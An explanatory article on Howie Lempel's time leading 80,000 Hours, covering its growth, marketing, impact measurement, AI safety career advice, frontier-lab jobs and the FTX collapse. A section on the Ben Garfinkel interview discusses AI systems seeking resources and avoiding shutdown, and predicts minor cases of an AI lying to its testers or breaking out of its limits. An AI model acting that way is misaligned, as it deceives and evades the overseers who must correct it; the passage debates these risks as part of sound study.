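# Howie Lempel's leadership of 80,000 Hours and its career advice on AI risk

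## Howie Lempel's roles and the growth of 80,000 Hours in 2022

80,000 Hours is a nonprofit that gives free career advice to people who want their work to help with large global problems. Its name refers to the rough number of hours in a working life. It ranks the risk of catastrophe from advanced AI first among global problems and points many readers towards careers in AI safety, which include technical, policy and supporting work that aims to reduce that risk. It is part of effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to work out how to help others the most. 80,000 Hours (2025) reported a 2024 survey in which 59% of respondents named the organisation as important in getting them involved in the movement. Howie Lempel became chief executive of 80,000 Hours in May 2022 and ran it for about six months.

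The advice reaches people through four programmes. The website carries articles on problems and careers, and the podcast runs long interviews with people who work on those problems. The job board lists vacancies. Advisers hold one-on-one calls with people who apply for them, and sometimes introduce them to someone in the field. A small marketing team, formed in January 2022, brings in new users, mostly through the website.

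In 2022, 80,000 Hours was not a separate legal entity. It was a project of Effective Ventures, a pair of charities, one British (EV UK) and one American (EV US), that also housed the Centre for Effective Altruism, Giving What We Can and about ten other projects. *Announcing Interim CEOs of EVF* (Cotton-Barratt and Kagan, 2023) explains that each project's leader ran it with a good deal of freedom and reported directly to the charities' boards, and that neither charity had a chief executive until November 2022. Lempel therefore led 80,000 Hours but did not head the organisation legally responsible for it. The project became independent in April 2025.

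### From grantmaking to chief executive

Lempel came to 80,000 Hours from grantmaking. Before that, according to 80,000 Hours' *Author archive*, he was a research assistant on US economic policy at the Brookings Institution, worked on white-collar crime at the Manhattan District Attorney's office, and spent two years at Yale Law School. He left Yale for Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), a large grantmaker that was then a project of the charity evaluator GiveWell. Open Philanthropy lists him as its first program officer for global catastrophic risks. In *Introducing Open Philanthropy's New Leadership Team*, its chief executive, Alexander Berger, dates that work to 2014.

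80,000 Hours hired Lempel in 2018 as a strategy researcher. By November 2020 he was chief of staff. He was one of four people who reported directly to the chief executive, Benjamin Todd, and managed Rob Wiblin, the head of the podcast.

Lempel took over from Todd in May 2022. In 80,000 Hours' announcement to readers, Todd wrote that after ten years in the role he had become less excited about overseeing several parts of the organisation's day-to-day running. He had asked the board to look into it, and the board recommended Lempel as the best person to take the organisation "to its next level of scale". Todd became president, a post with no set duties, and hoped to advise on strategy, write and help with outreach. He expected a smooth transition, partly because Lempel was already doing several parts of the job.

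In his own note in the same announcement, Lempel said he would send a first update on his plans after the second quarter and did not currently expect it to contain any major change of strategic direction. The board had picked him to make the organisation bigger, and he said he was excited about the four programmes' existing plans to scale up.

The two men expected the transfer to take about a month, so Lempel was fully in charge from roughly June. In the second week of November the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, and he went on leave to become interim chief executive of EV UK. Brenton Mayer, who had run internal systems, took over 80,000 Hours as interim chief executive in December.

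| Period | Lempel's position | Who ran 80,000 Hours |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 to May 2022 | Strategy researcher, later chief of staff | Benjamin Todd |
| May to mid-November 2022 | Chief executive | Lempel |
| Mid-November 2022 to autumn 2023 | On leave, interim chief executive of EV UK | Brenton Mayer, from December 2022 |
| Autumn 2023 onwards | Leaving for Open Philanthropy | Mayer, then Niel Bowerman from January 2024 |

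Lempel decided in October 2023 not to return. He announced this in Effective Ventures' *Announcing Rob Gledhill as the new CEO of EV UK*, writing that he would take a new role with Open Philanthropy. When 80,000 Hours (2023) advertised for a successor on 29 November 2023, it still described him as "our CEO", a year after he had last done the job. He was formally chief executive for about eighteen months. He has since left Open Philanthropy's leadership too, and Forethought's *Howie Lempel* describes him as an adviser to people and organisations working on the transition to advanced AI.

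### A growth plan from 2020

The plans to scale up began under Todd. Todd (2021), in *80,000 Hours Annual Review*, set out a two-year plan he had first written for large donors in November 2020. Two years earlier, he had been unsure how cost-effective the programmes were and had leaned towards improving them before expanding. By 2020 he had come to think that each programme worked on its own terms, and he proposed adding the equivalent of 4.5 full-time staff in 2021 and 7.5 in 2022.

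Todd's plan was ambitious, since the organisation had just missed a much smaller target, adding about one person in 2020 when it had aimed for 2.5. According to 80,000 Hours' review of 2021 and 2022, the core team grew from 14 full-time equivalents in December 2020 to 25 in December 2022, one fewer than the plan would have produced.

The same review reported that podcast listening had doubled between 2020 and 2022, and that job board clicks and one-on-one calls had tripled. 80,000 Hours later published yearly figures that show the timing of this growth more clearly.

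| | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Podcast listening hours | 128,881 | 195,902 | 275,194 | 306,205 |
| Job board clicks | 146,532 | 221,906 | 431,602 | 781,381 |
| Advising calls | 284 | 831 | 1,423 | 1,507 |
| Website engagement hours | 108,737 | 86,822 | 119,649 | 153,164 |
| Staff and contractors (full-time equivalent) | 14.7 | 16.1 | 24.1 | 34.0 |
| Costs, in millions of dollars | 3.15 | 3.41 | 6.66 | 9.09 |

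Advising calls increased fivefold. The tripling reported in the review is for all of the one-on-one team's work, and the 2020 total included calls for a headhunting service that 80,000 Hours paused in January 2021.

The figures don't show how much of this growth was due to Lempel. Nearly half of the two-year rise in listening and in advising calls had already happened by the end of 2021, under Todd, as had about a quarter of the rise in job board clicks. Todd also led for the first four months of 2022. After Lempel left, job board clicks rose by another 81% in a year and headcount by about 40%. The data show no distinct change during Lempel's six months, but yearly totals would be unlikely to reveal one.

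Lempel probably deserves more credit for the podcast's growth as Wiblin's manager than as chief executive. Similarly, hiring jumped in 2022, but the plan and much of the groundwork came earlier, when he was chief of staff. He seems to have helped build and sustain the growth, but not to have started it. Marketing was the one large expansion that sped up while he was chief executive.

### What $2.65 million of marketing bought

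80,000 Hours decided in mid-2021 to hire someone to work on outreach full time. Bella Forristal started in the role in January 2022 and spent some months on small pilots. By May the organisation was on course to quadruple its yearly rate of subscriber growth, and in mid-2022, just after Lempel took over, it decided to put much more money and staff into outreach. It spent about $120,000 on marketing in 2021 and $2.65m in 2022, according to Forristal's account for 80,000 Hours. The 2022 spending included $1.04m on free books for new newsletter subscribers, $910,000 on sponsored placements with online creators and $338,000 on digital advertisements.

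Outside money made this possible. Good Ventures' *80,000 Hours — Marketing* lists a $3m grant for marketing and advertising, dated June 2022 and recommended by Open Philanthropy. Forristal designed and ran the work. Lempel's role was that of chief executive, and when 80,000 Hours later described the post for his successor, it listed strategy and relations with key donors among the duties. The scale-up can count as a decision of his tenure, though it built on a hire and pilots inherited from Todd's tenure.

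About 167,000 people subscribed to the newsletter in 2022, up from 30,000 the year before. Time spent on the website grew much less. It fell by 20% in 2021 and rose by 38% in 2022, which left it only about 10% above its 2020 level. When 80,000 Hours posted its two-year review on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader called Cillian asked about the website's modest growth. Cillian estimated that marketing spending had grown around tenfold, even without the free books, while engagement had risen by between 10% and 40%, depending on the starting year.

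Forristal answered at length. Most of the money went out in the second half of 2022, so she compared second halves only. On that basis engagement fell by 6% from 2020 to 2021 and then rose by 59%, which makes 50% over the two years. She conceded that this was still far behind the growth in spending, and gave further reasons:

- She had aimed at reaching new people, and had put almost no effort into getting existing users to read more.
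- People who arrive through marketing are on average less interested in the advice than people who find it in other ways.
- Old articles lose readers by default, as they go out of date and search engines push them down.
- The measure left out time spent reading the free books, which she put at tens of thousands of hours at least.
- Early 2020 was a freak period, because the site had material on COVID-19 when few others did.

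Arden Koehler, who ran the website, added that in 2019 her team had stopped updating its popular career guide in favour of a new series for a more specialised audience, and that the COVID-19 spike had hidden the resulting drop. Staff shortages had also held back new articles in 2021.

Comparing the second halves is reasonable because it matches the spending to the months in which it could have had an effect, and excludes a spike that marketing shouldn't be expected to match. Still, a 50% rise in reading time is small for a twentyfold increase in spending, and some of the other explanations are hard to check. For example, Forristal thought new users often took time to become engaged, and website engagement did rise by a further 28% in 2023. But 80,000 Hours also brought back its career guide in a new edition that year, and credits it with a rise of about 30% in weekly engagement over the following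 six months.

Her point about less interested readers turned out to matter most. In 2025, well after Lempel's time, an internal analysis suggested that the advertisements were not attracting especially promising users as cheaply as the organisation wanted. 80,000 Hours cut its marketing budget from about $3m a year to about $1m, dropping most paid advertising and sponsorship but keeping the book giveaway. The analysis covered the same channels used in 2022, but only spending from 2023 on, so it does not directly assess that year's marketing.

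Fast growth also led to some ordinary mistakes. 80,000 Hours' *Our mistakes* lists an email, clicked on by about 3,250 people, that gave the wrong instructions for claiming a free book. It also lists a budget that assumed salaries would rise by 7% in 2022, when they rose by 15%. This was one of several underestimates that led the organisation to raise another $1.25m mid-year.

### Counting changed careers

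Subscribers and reading hours are easy to count, but they are only indirect measures of 80,000 Hours' impact. An advertisement helps only if someone sees it, reads on, is persuaded, changes career because of it, and then does more good in the new job than in the old one. People who change careers do so about two years, on average, after first hearing of the organisation, so nobody in 2022 could have known what that year's marketing had achieved.

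Koehler called engagement time "only a very rough proxy" for impact. Her team had acted on that view when it gave up the career guide in favor of advice it thought was more useful, even though fewer people would read it. She was no longer sure that decision was right, because users later reported that the guide had helped them a great deal. The guide's popularity may have been better evidence of its usefulness than the team assumed.

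80,000 Hours measured its impact by counting plan changes, meaning careers that changed at least partly because of its help. Under the system in use in 2018, a person counted if they said that they had shifted their plans because of 80,000 Hours and expected to have more impact as a result. Staff then scored each change at 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 points, based on how much more good they expected it to do than would have happened otherwise, and added up the points. In the examples that 80,000 Hours gave, starting graduate school with a view to AI safety might score 10, and becoming an AI strategy researcher at OpenAI might score 100.

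This way of counting has a flaw when several groups help the same person. Suppose one group spends 49 hours on someone and another spends one hour, and the change needed help from both. Each group can then claim full credit. If either group's help would have been enough alone, neither can claim any credit. 80,000 Hours described both cases itself and said it had found no better method.

The answers people gave were a more damaging problem. Ajeya Cotra, a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy, went back to some of the people behind the top plan changes in the 2018 review and asked in more detail what they would have done without 80,000 Hours. Some described its role as significantly smaller than the review had claimed. Cotra estimated that the evaluation had overstated 80,000 Hours' impact on the changes it tracked by a factor of two. 80,000 Hours called this the most important mistake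 it found in 2019. When it re-examined its ratings, five changes that it had rated at 100 or more fell short of its new standard.

A factor of two was enough to change the picture. 80,000 Hours had reckoned in 2018 that every 100 points cost it 0.45 years of staff time, and that a typical change rated 100 was worth at least a year of work as useful as its own staff's. The benefit was thus more than double the cost. Halve the impact and the two come out nearly level. (The sum leaves out the future effects of past work, among other things, so it was never a full account.)

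The organisation replaced the points with two measures. "Criteria-based plan changes" cover many people and are quick to rate. Each "top plan change" gets a detailed case study, which staff use to work out a figure in discounted, impact-adjusted peak years (DIPYs). In 2020 the organisation recorded 188 criteria-based plan changes and a net 11 top plan changes.

Mayer, who had been responsible for impact evaluation until late 2022, criticised the DIPY in the forum discussion of 80,000 Hours' review, though he considered it the closest he had come to a good single measure. He said that it lags by years, takes hundreds of hours to put together, and depends on judgement calls on which different people, and even the same people at different times, tend to disagree. Most of the case studies rely on 80,000 Hours' own staff questioning the people concerned, who may want to please them, and outsiders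 cannot see the results. He added that the DIPY captures only a small part of the organisation's impact and none of its side effects on others. Mayer preferred to weigh several sources together, including user surveys, outside surveys and usage data.

That is a sensible response to bad measures, but it left the expansion of 2021 and 2022 untested. After 2018 and 2019 had each produced fewer plan changes than 2017 on a larger budget, Todd's plan assumed that plan changes would grow about as fast as staff, or slightly slower. The staff last analysed top plan changes in 2020. In the same forum discussion, they said they thought cost-effectiveness per staff member had since gone down, but weren't sure by how much. One of them judged marketing significantly less cost-effective per dollar than the other work.

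The organisation still planned to keep growing. The website version of 80,000 Hours' two-year review gives a baseline budget, excluding marketing, of $8.8m for 2023 and $13.7m for 2024. The forum version gives provisional "expansion" budgets of $10m and $15.5m, also excluding marketing. An amendment in March 2023, when Mayer was already in charge, reduced these from $12m and $17m. Costs for the whole organisation were $9.09m in 2023 and $10.38m in 2024, the latter well below either plan for that year.

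## How strongly to steer people towards AI safety careers

Misunderstood advice does more harm when it reaches more people. Advice about AI is easy to misunderstand because it can mix up three claims: that AI risk is the world's most pressing problem, that most people who want to do good should work on it, and that a particular person, given her training and prospects, should switch to working on it.

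Even if AI safety is the most pressing problem, it doesn't follow that one more person working on it would do the most good, or that any particular person should switch to it. The first people to work on a problem usually find the most useful openings, so later arrivals add less. Someone who is excellent at other work also gives that work up by switching. In a note dated July 2022, 80,000 Hours called AI safety "probably the most pressing problem of our time" and added that it was important for people to work on other issues too.

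### The case for AI careers, premise by premise

The case for an AI safety career depends on the scale of the risk, how few people work on it, the chance of making progress, and personal fit, meaning how well someone is likely to do in a job compared with other jobs they could take. These factors roughly multiply, so a huge problem is still a poor choice for someone who can do nothing about it.

On the scale of the problem, 80,000 Hours expects AI to transform the world within decades. Its main statement of the case in 2022 was a profile on preventing an AI-related catastrophe. It summarised the profile as arguing that AI could bring enormous benefits but also severe risks, possibly existential ones, which could kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. The organisation has since divided the subject into separate problems. In September 2026, the menu of *How to use your career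 to reduce AI risk* listed "loss of control" first among its core problems, followed by extreme concentration of power. Its "emerging priorities" included catastrophic misuse of AI and the gradual disempowerment of humans. Pandemics, factory farming and global health were still core problems, even after the organisation decided in 2025 to focus on artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system able to do the full range of human cognitive work.

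The premise that AI safety is neglected has weakened the most. In 2020 the field was tiny, so one additional capable person could make a visible difference. By 2024 80,000 Hours was telling readers that the field had grown a lot and offered many more places to work. More jobs make the field easier to enter, but they also mean that the next entrant is probably needed less than the last, unless the risk or the amount of useful work has grown as fast.

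The chance of progress is harder to judge. 80,000 Hours points to technical research on making AI systems behave as intended, government policy, companies' own safety rules, and security against the theft of models, but none of these areas has a demonstrated solution. There is also an old worry that nobody can steer a technological revolution from a distance. For example, a farmer who disliked the spread of agriculture could not have stopped it, because any group that refused to farm would have lost out to neighbours who accepted it.

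Personal fit decides what the other premises mean for one reader, and it is the part that a ranking of problems leaves out.

### Lempel's interview with Ben Garfinkel

Lempel's fullest public engagement with these arguments appears to be a podcast interview he hosted with Ben Garfinkel, a research fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The interview, which runs for more than two and a half hours, was released in July 2020, almost two years before Lempel became chief executive. *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020) introduces Garfinkel as someone who wants the field of AI safety to keep growing but thinks its founding arguments have had too little scrutiny, given how much money and how many careers now depend on them.

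Those arguments come mostly from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and from essays by Eliezer Yudkowsky. They concern accidents, in which a very capable system pursues something its designers did not intend. Garfinkel wanted to present the case fairly before criticizing it, and spent about the first 45 minutes doing so.

Garfinkel first questioned the classic story in which a single AI system goes from unremarkable to overwhelmingly powerful before anyone can react. He thought it more natural to expect AI systems to gradually become more general and take over more tasks year by year. By the time one system could do everything a person can do, many others would already beat people at most things. People would have seen milder versions of the safety problems and had some time to build institutions. He compared this to climate change, where forewarning has not solved the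 problem but is still much better than waking up one day to a different climate.

Garfinkel also doubted that developers would build a powerful AI system and only then discover its goals. He explained this most clearly in *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*, a written Q&A held after the episode's release. He argued that a system's goals and abilities usually develop together during training. A cleaning robot trained purely to minimise dust, for example, will start doing absurd things long before it could take over the world, and probably before it can work a door knob, so the developer will notice and change the goal. Where nobody can write down a sensible goal, sane developers will hold back the product until they have a better method, such as having the system learn its users' preferences.

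The remaining objection is that even if most possible goals would give an AI system reason to seek power, it does not follow that a real system probably will. Bostrom pointed out that acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown would help an AI system achieve most goals it might have. Garfinkel replied that most possible ways of building an aeroplane leave at least one window open, yet nobody expects to fly in such a plane. We learn little from counting designs unless we also know how people choose among them. If the process that produces AI systems favours harmless ones, that may outweigh the large number of harmful designs.

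These are good objections to the arguments as first written, but a pessimist could answer each of them. A reader named Elliot pointed out that even if AI progress is fairly smooth, one group might reach AGI months before the next, which could be long enough to pull ahead. Garfinkel said he was unsure how uneven progress would have to be for that to happen. He also did not expect several badly misaligned systems to keep one another in check, just as endangered gorillas should not count on wars between humans to protect them.

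Another commenter thought that GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, looked more like the picture of goals and abilities that Garfinkel rejected. Such a model gets most of its general ability by learning to predict text, and developers shape its behaviour largely afterwards. This weakens the claim that goals and abilities must develop together, but not the point that developers can watch for bad behaviour as they go.

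Elliot replied to the aeroplane argument by saying that power is useful. A developer who lets a system gather resources may get more done than one who forbids it, so competition could favour the dangerous design. Garfinkel's principle that one should look at the process then counts against his argument. They disagreed about what training and competition reward, an empirical question that neither side could settle in 2020.

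In the same written answers, Garfinkel put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI in the next century at 0.1% to 1%. A reader recalled him saying on the podcast that his estimate had dropped by an order of magnitude, and inferred that it had started at 1% to 10%. Garfinkel thought those numbers reasonable. He described his estimate as low for people in the field but "more than high enough to justify a lot of work and concern".

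A tenfold cut in the estimated value of AI safety work still matters a great deal for career advice. If the work had looked thirty times as valuable as the next best cause, it would still lead by three to one, but if it had looked five times as valuable, it would now come second. Garfinkel still ranked AI among the best areas to work in, but he worried about signalling that people doing well in something quite different should switch. Before advocating that, he told Lempel, "I would really want the arguments to be much more sussed out".

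The interview is poor evidence of Lempel's own views, because he was asking the questions and the introduction he shares with his colleagues Rob Wiblin and Keiran Harris attributes the doubts to Garfinkel. Wiblin said the whole team had been keen on the interview and had sent Lempel to Oxford to do it. This shows that the team, including Lempel, was willing to give a critic a long hearing in front of the people the organisation was advising.

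One commenter complained that the objections were not new. Garfinkel agreed, and said Robin Hanson and Katja Grace had written good critiques more than a decade earlier. He suspected that people in effective altruism had deferred too much to one another, and that they often underestimated how uncertain and how optimistic the movement's prominent members were. He also complained that the newer arguments for AI risk, some of which he found more plausible, existed mainly as a few blog posts. That gap has since narrowed, and the reading list for *Ben Garfinkel on AI Governance*, a later Hear This Idea interview, includes Joseph Carlsmith's report on existential risk from power-seeking AI and Garfinkel's review of it.

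He made a prediction that can be tested. If training methods tended to produce deceptive systems, he wrote, he would expect "some failed or non-catastrophic acts of deception to be observed first". He had in mind events such as an AI system lying to its testers or breaking out of its limits without lasting harm. Each such event is evidence against the view that the first visible failure will be catastrophic. But the gradual progress he found reassuring helps only if developers understand the warning and fix the cause, not just the symptom, before they build the next system. Competition gives them a reason to hurry, so a growing record of small failures could confirm his forecast and still be bad news.

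### What readers thought they had been told

In early 2020, Brenton Mayer of 80,000 Hours asked several highly engaged members of effective altruism what they thought the organisation's view of AI was, and then asked the staff for their actual views. The members thought 80,000 Hours valued AI careers two to five times more highly, relative to other longtermist priorities, than it did. (Longtermist priorities are those chosen mainly for their effect on the far future, such as preventing engineered pandemics.) The members also thought it wanted AI to get about twice the share of the movement's labour that it actually wanted.

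The poll was informal and covered only a handful of people, so the range is rough. But they were some of the organisation's closest readers. A November 2019 forum post had also described 80,000 Hours as having "a single, narrow focus on recruiting people to AI safety". The organisation accepted that its output from about 2017 to 2019 had given that impression.

An example with invented numbers shows why an error of this size matters. Suppose the staff believe that, for two people equally suited to their jobs, a career in AI safety does three times as much good as one in pandemic prevention. A biologist with ten years' training would be six times as effective in pandemic prevention as in AI safety. Her work would then do 3 units of good in AI safety (3 × 1) and 6 in pandemic prevention (1 × 6), so she should stay in pandemic prevention. Now suppose she trusts the staff completely but misreads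 how strongly they favour AI.

| Her reading of the staff's view | AI safety | Pandemic prevention | Her conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times as valuable (correct) | 3 | 6 | Stay |
| 6 times (twice too high) | 6 | 6 | Toss-up |
| 9 times (three times too high) | 9 | 6 | Switch |
| 15 times (five times too high) | 15 | 6 | Switch |

At the lowest figure in the poll's range, she is undecided. At any higher figure she switches, and by the staff's own judgment she then does half as much good as before. The mistake does the most damage to people with strong fit elsewhere, because anyone without that advantage should have switched anyway.

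80,000 Hours responded by publishing broader lists of problems and career paths and by voicing doubts about the focus on AI. It did the latter mainly through the Garfinkel episode, which was probably not a reaction to the poll, since Garfinkel recalled recording it about a year before it was released. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that it was already considering several of these steps.

80,000 Hours held back from the bluntest remedy, a post saying that it believed "the majority of EAs should not be working on AI". A similar earlier post, about earning to give (taking a well-paid job to donate much of the income), had left readers with a much stronger message than the staff intended. The staff feared a similar overreaction about AI, which was still their top priority.

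Something like that overreaction seems to have happened anyway. By July 2022, two months after Lempel became chief executive, the organisation said in an unsigned note that its recent content had more likely underemphasised how highly it prioritised AI. The note gives no cause for the change.

Understating the case for AI safety can also lead people to choose the wrong career. Take a programmer who would be twice as effective in pandemic prevention as in AI safety. On the staff's assumed view that AI safety is three times as valuable, he would still have more impact there, by 3 to 2. If the website leaves him thinking that it is only one and a half times as valuable, he will choose pandemic prevention and lose a third of his potential impact. Changing the emphasis on AI cannot correct both readers at once. Stating a multiplier, with advice on how to weigh it against fit, would come closer,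 though it would make a rough judgement look more exact than it is.

### Jobs at the companies building frontier AI

The advice is hardest to give when a job might both reduce and increase the risk. The companies that build the most capable AI systems also employ many safety researchers, and people often learn the skills for safety work by making AI more capable. 80,000 Hours asked 22 well-informed people in 2022 whether someone worried about AI should take roles that advance its capabilities. It received 11 answers, which it published in *Anonymous advice*.

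Experts disagree sharply. One wrote that no plan existed for keeping AGI from destroying the world, and that publishing advances or drawing others into the field was unacceptable. Another argued that some safety problems take years of work, whatever tools are available. If a problem takes 20 years to solve without an AGI to study and 10 years with one, and humanity will have only 5 years after AGI arrives, then reaching AGI sooner loses time humanity needs to solve it.

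On the other side, an expert noted that about 6,000 authors attended the 2021 NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. One more person would increase that number by a six-thousandth, while a safety-minded researcher might gain real influence over the field. But as another respondent wrote, a few top researchers account for a large share of progress, and they are the people companies most want to hire, so one recruit could add much more than a six-thousandth. A tiny share of an enormous harm can also be large, and the case for AI safety careers itself relies on the idea that small contributions matter when the stakes are very high.

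Several answers depended on the details of the job. One expert would steer people away from work that makes training large models more efficient, unless it clearly helped safety or came with careful precautions, but told students not to worry about most projects. A second thought the skills junior technical staff gained would probably outweigh the harm they did, but that fundraising or generating excitement for a company looked bad unless one trusted the company. This respondent and another expert both warned that people absorb the opinions around them. The other expert could imagine someone joining OpenAI or DeepMind to learn, making friends there, and coming to dismiss the risk without hearing a good argument for doing so.

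The eleven answers can't show which opinion is most common, because 80,000 Hours picked its experts for their range of views and half did not reply. Anonymity let people speak freely, but it also means readers can't tell whether any of them worked for the companies in question.

80,000 Hours published its own advice in June 2023. *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (80,000 Hours, 2023) gives the verdict "it's complicated", and staff revised it substantially in August 2024. Koehler (2024) introduced the revision on the Effective Altruism Forum, explaining that events over the previous year had made the organisation more concerned about working for these companies. The revised article mentions that safety-focused employees resigned from OpenAI in spring 2024, and that until May of that year the company had used financial incentives to get departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise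 it.

80,000 Hours says that safety research, some governance work, designing rules for releasing models, and information security may be among the best jobs available, even at a company that is making the world more dangerous overall. It says most other jobs at such a company, including those in product and marketing, mainly help the company succeed and so speed up AI. As a rule of thumb, it advises against work that mainly accelerates progress towards transformative AI, but it allows exceptions.

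One exception is the "hardware overhang" argument for speeding up AI development. If developers slow down while chipmakers carry on, unused computing power builds up, and progress may later be faster and more dangerous. Critics answer that the rush to build AI makes chipmakers expand, so moving faster now could add to the overhang. The argument works only if chip supply grows mostly independently of demand from AI companies, which is difficult to believe because those companies buy so many chips.

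80,000 Hours more firmly rejects the excuse that someone else would do a harmful job anyway. A company usually offers a job to the person it expects to do it best, so accepting probably means more of the harmful work gets done. High salaries and fast hiring also suggest that talent is scarce.

The dispute became most heated over the job board, where listings have little room for such distinctions. In 2023 a critic complained to staff that the board listed jobs at OpenAI and Anthropic under AI safety without warning applicants, and that some of the jobs looked like lobbying or engineering support. In *80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the Job Board*, Raemon (2024) accused OpenAI of manipulation, recklessness and neglect of serious safety work. Raemon accepted that some individuals might reasonably work there, but did not think effective altruist organisations should give the company free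 help with recruitment.

The person running the board agreed with much of this and had lost confidence that OpenAI would prioritise work on existential safety. Since the news about the company a month earlier, the board had listed OpenAI jobs only in information security and direct safety work. It would keep those listings because they were not endorsements of the employer, and because the world was still better off with talented people in those roles. The board's purpose was to show people jobs where they could work on a major problem or gain the skills to do so.

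Critics replied that readers who trusted 80,000 Hours would take a listing as an endorsement whatever the staff meant by it, and some asked for warning labels. The 2020 poll partly supports this objection, since even the organisation's closest readers had misjudged its views on AI by a wide margin. Defenders said that OpenAI would fill the posts regardless, so it was better that they went to people who cared about safety. This argument is stronger for real safety posts than for capabilities jobs, because a more careful employee in a safety post is better at the work of making AI safe.

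The case for recommending a safety job fails if the job is safety work in name only. One participant in the thread asked what evidence would persuade 80,000 Hours that a supposed safety job was a sham, and argued that the people who could safely take such jobs needed more context and skill than the job board selected for. The article on frontier companies advises readers to investigate the employer, discuss the choice with others and be willing to leave. Someone who goes straight from the job board to the employer's listing may never see that advice.

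## The collapse of FTX and the limits of doing good through ambition

Critics of the job board feared that readers would take a listing as an endorsement. 80,000 Hours had endorsed Sam Bankman-Fried explicitly, presenting him as a model of earning to give until the week that FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange he founded, collapsed. The collapse also ended Lempel's time in charge.

### The model donor

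The argument for earning to give is that a donor can often pay for more good work than she could do herself. A well-paid trader can cover the wages of several researchers or campaigners, who may well be better at those jobs than she would be. 80,000 Hours' *Sam Bankman-Fried*, a "reader story" on its website, describes him reasoning this way after a talk by William MacAskill, a co-founder of the organisation. According to Fortune (2022), MacAskill pitched the idea to him at a lunch in 2012, when Bankman-Fried was an undergraduate at MIT. He went to work for the trading firm Jane Street and said he gave away about half his salary. He later founded Alameda Research, a cryptocurrency trading firm, and, in 2019, FTX.

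80,000 Hours recorded a podcast interview with Bankman-Fried in February 2022 and released it in April, the month before Lempel became chief executive. The host, Rob Wiblin, introduced Bankman-Fried as the biggest single source of funding committed to effective altruist and longtermist projects (80,000 Hours, 2022, transcript). Wiblin told listeners how to apply to the FTX Future Fund, Bankman-Fried's grantmaking programme, and mentioned that Bankman-Fried slept on a beanbag and lived with roommates. He also said he didn't doubt that Bankman-Fried would give his fortune away, since cars and yachts didn't appeal to him. Bankman-Fried estimated that there was a less than 10% chance he would end up with under $1bn to give.

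Lempel had been Wiblin's manager, but nothing suggests he shaped the interview. Wiblin later said colleagues rarely checked the substance of the posts he and his producer wrote to go with episodes. But Lempel then ran the organisation for six months while the praise stayed online.

FTX had lent its customers' deposits to Alameda, which lost much of the money. The exchange filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, and early estimates put customer losses at $8bn to $10bn. Prosecutors charged Bankman-Fried that December. A jury convicted him of fraud and conspiracy in November 2023, and in March 2024 a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

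### A certain $1 billion or a chance of $15 billion

The text that accompanied the interview compared donating $1bn for certain with taking a 10% chance of donating $15bn and a 90% chance of donating nothing. The expected value of the gamble is 0.1 × $15bn, or $1.5bn, so a philanthropist who cares only about the average amount donated should take it. Someone offered $1m or a 10% chance of $15m to keep for himself should take the $1m, because he would be devastated to end up with nothing and barely happier with $15m than with $1m. The text called the high-risk approach to philanthropy "totally rational".

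Bankman-Fried said he had used much the same method to decide to start FTX. He was the most optimistic person at the company and gave the exchange a 20% chance of success. Big exchanges made a few billion dollars a year, so he divided by five and got an expected $400m a year.

For the philanthropist, the argument assumes that $15bn does fifteen times as much good as $1bn. The gamble succeeds one time in ten, so it is worth taking only if $15bn does more than ten times as much good as $1bn, which means the average dollar of the $15bn must do more than two-thirds as much good as the average dollar of the $1bn.

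How quickly returns fall depends on how much money a field already has. Wiblin later estimated that a $15bn foundation working on the neglected problems Bankman-Fried favoured would multiply the resources going to them by between two and five. He also recalled that 80,000 Hours' framework for comparing problems implies logarithmic returns if tractability is held constant, meaning that each doubling of a field's resources does the same amount of good. Combining these two assumptions gives the results below, with the good done by the certain $1bn set at 1.

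| Effect of donating $15bn | Certain $1bn | 10% chance of $15bn |
|---|---|---|
| Does fifteen times as much good as $1bn | 1 | 1.50 |
| Doubles the field's resources, logarithmic returns | 1 | 1.07 |
| Triples them | 1 | 0.88 |
| Multiplies them by five | 1 | 0.68 |

So the gamble is slightly better than the certain $1bn at the bottom of Wiblin's range and worse over most of it. Wiblin saw a case for either option but leaned towards the certain $1bn. He would take the gamble if the amounts were in millions instead of billions, because $15m would add less than 1% to the field's funding and returns would hardly fall.

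One reader thought altruists should probably take the gamble even with billions. By his rough estimate, the safe option is better only if the last dollar does about a third as much good as the first, and he thought donors could find better uses for the money than that. Wiblin had guessed that the last grant would do less than half as much good per dollar as the first. Their views were fairly close, and they disagreed mainly about how many good projects still needed money.

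The gamble has two problems besides diminishing returns. Donors whose money comes from business tend to get richer and poorer together, so a gamble may fail just when other funding has become scarce. And in the puzzle a lost bet leaves everyone where they started, whereas real failures usually leave some people worse off. If failure does other people as much harm as losing L billion dollars in donations, the gamble is worth 1.5 − 0.9L, which drops below 1 once L exceeds about 0.56, even if returns never diminish. A foundation's collapse might do that much damage just by stranding people who built organisations and careers around its money, and FTX's customers lost many times more than that.

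That sum treats a dollar lost by a customer as equal to a dollar donated, but many effective altruists think a well-placed donation does far more good than the same dollar in a fairly rich person's account. If it does twenty times as much good, an $8bn loss to customers counts as only $0.4bn in donations, and the gamble again looks worth taking. More careful arithmetic is therefore not enough to rule out what happened at FTX. A rule against taking other people's money has to hold whatever the result of the calculation. In an essay drafted that November, one critic argued that the fraud was the central issue and that risky bets and lost donations were secondary.

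Wiblin published his clarification after the journalist Matt Yglesias criticised the example. He conceded that "totally rational" was at best an oversimplification, and said he had meant to praise thinking in terms of expected value, not maximising dollars. He said he had held the more cautious view for as long as he could recall. A reader asked why, then, he had published something he considered severely misguided. Wiblin answered that almost no listeners would ever control billions, and that he had wanted to explain the basic idea to people who were taking too little risk.

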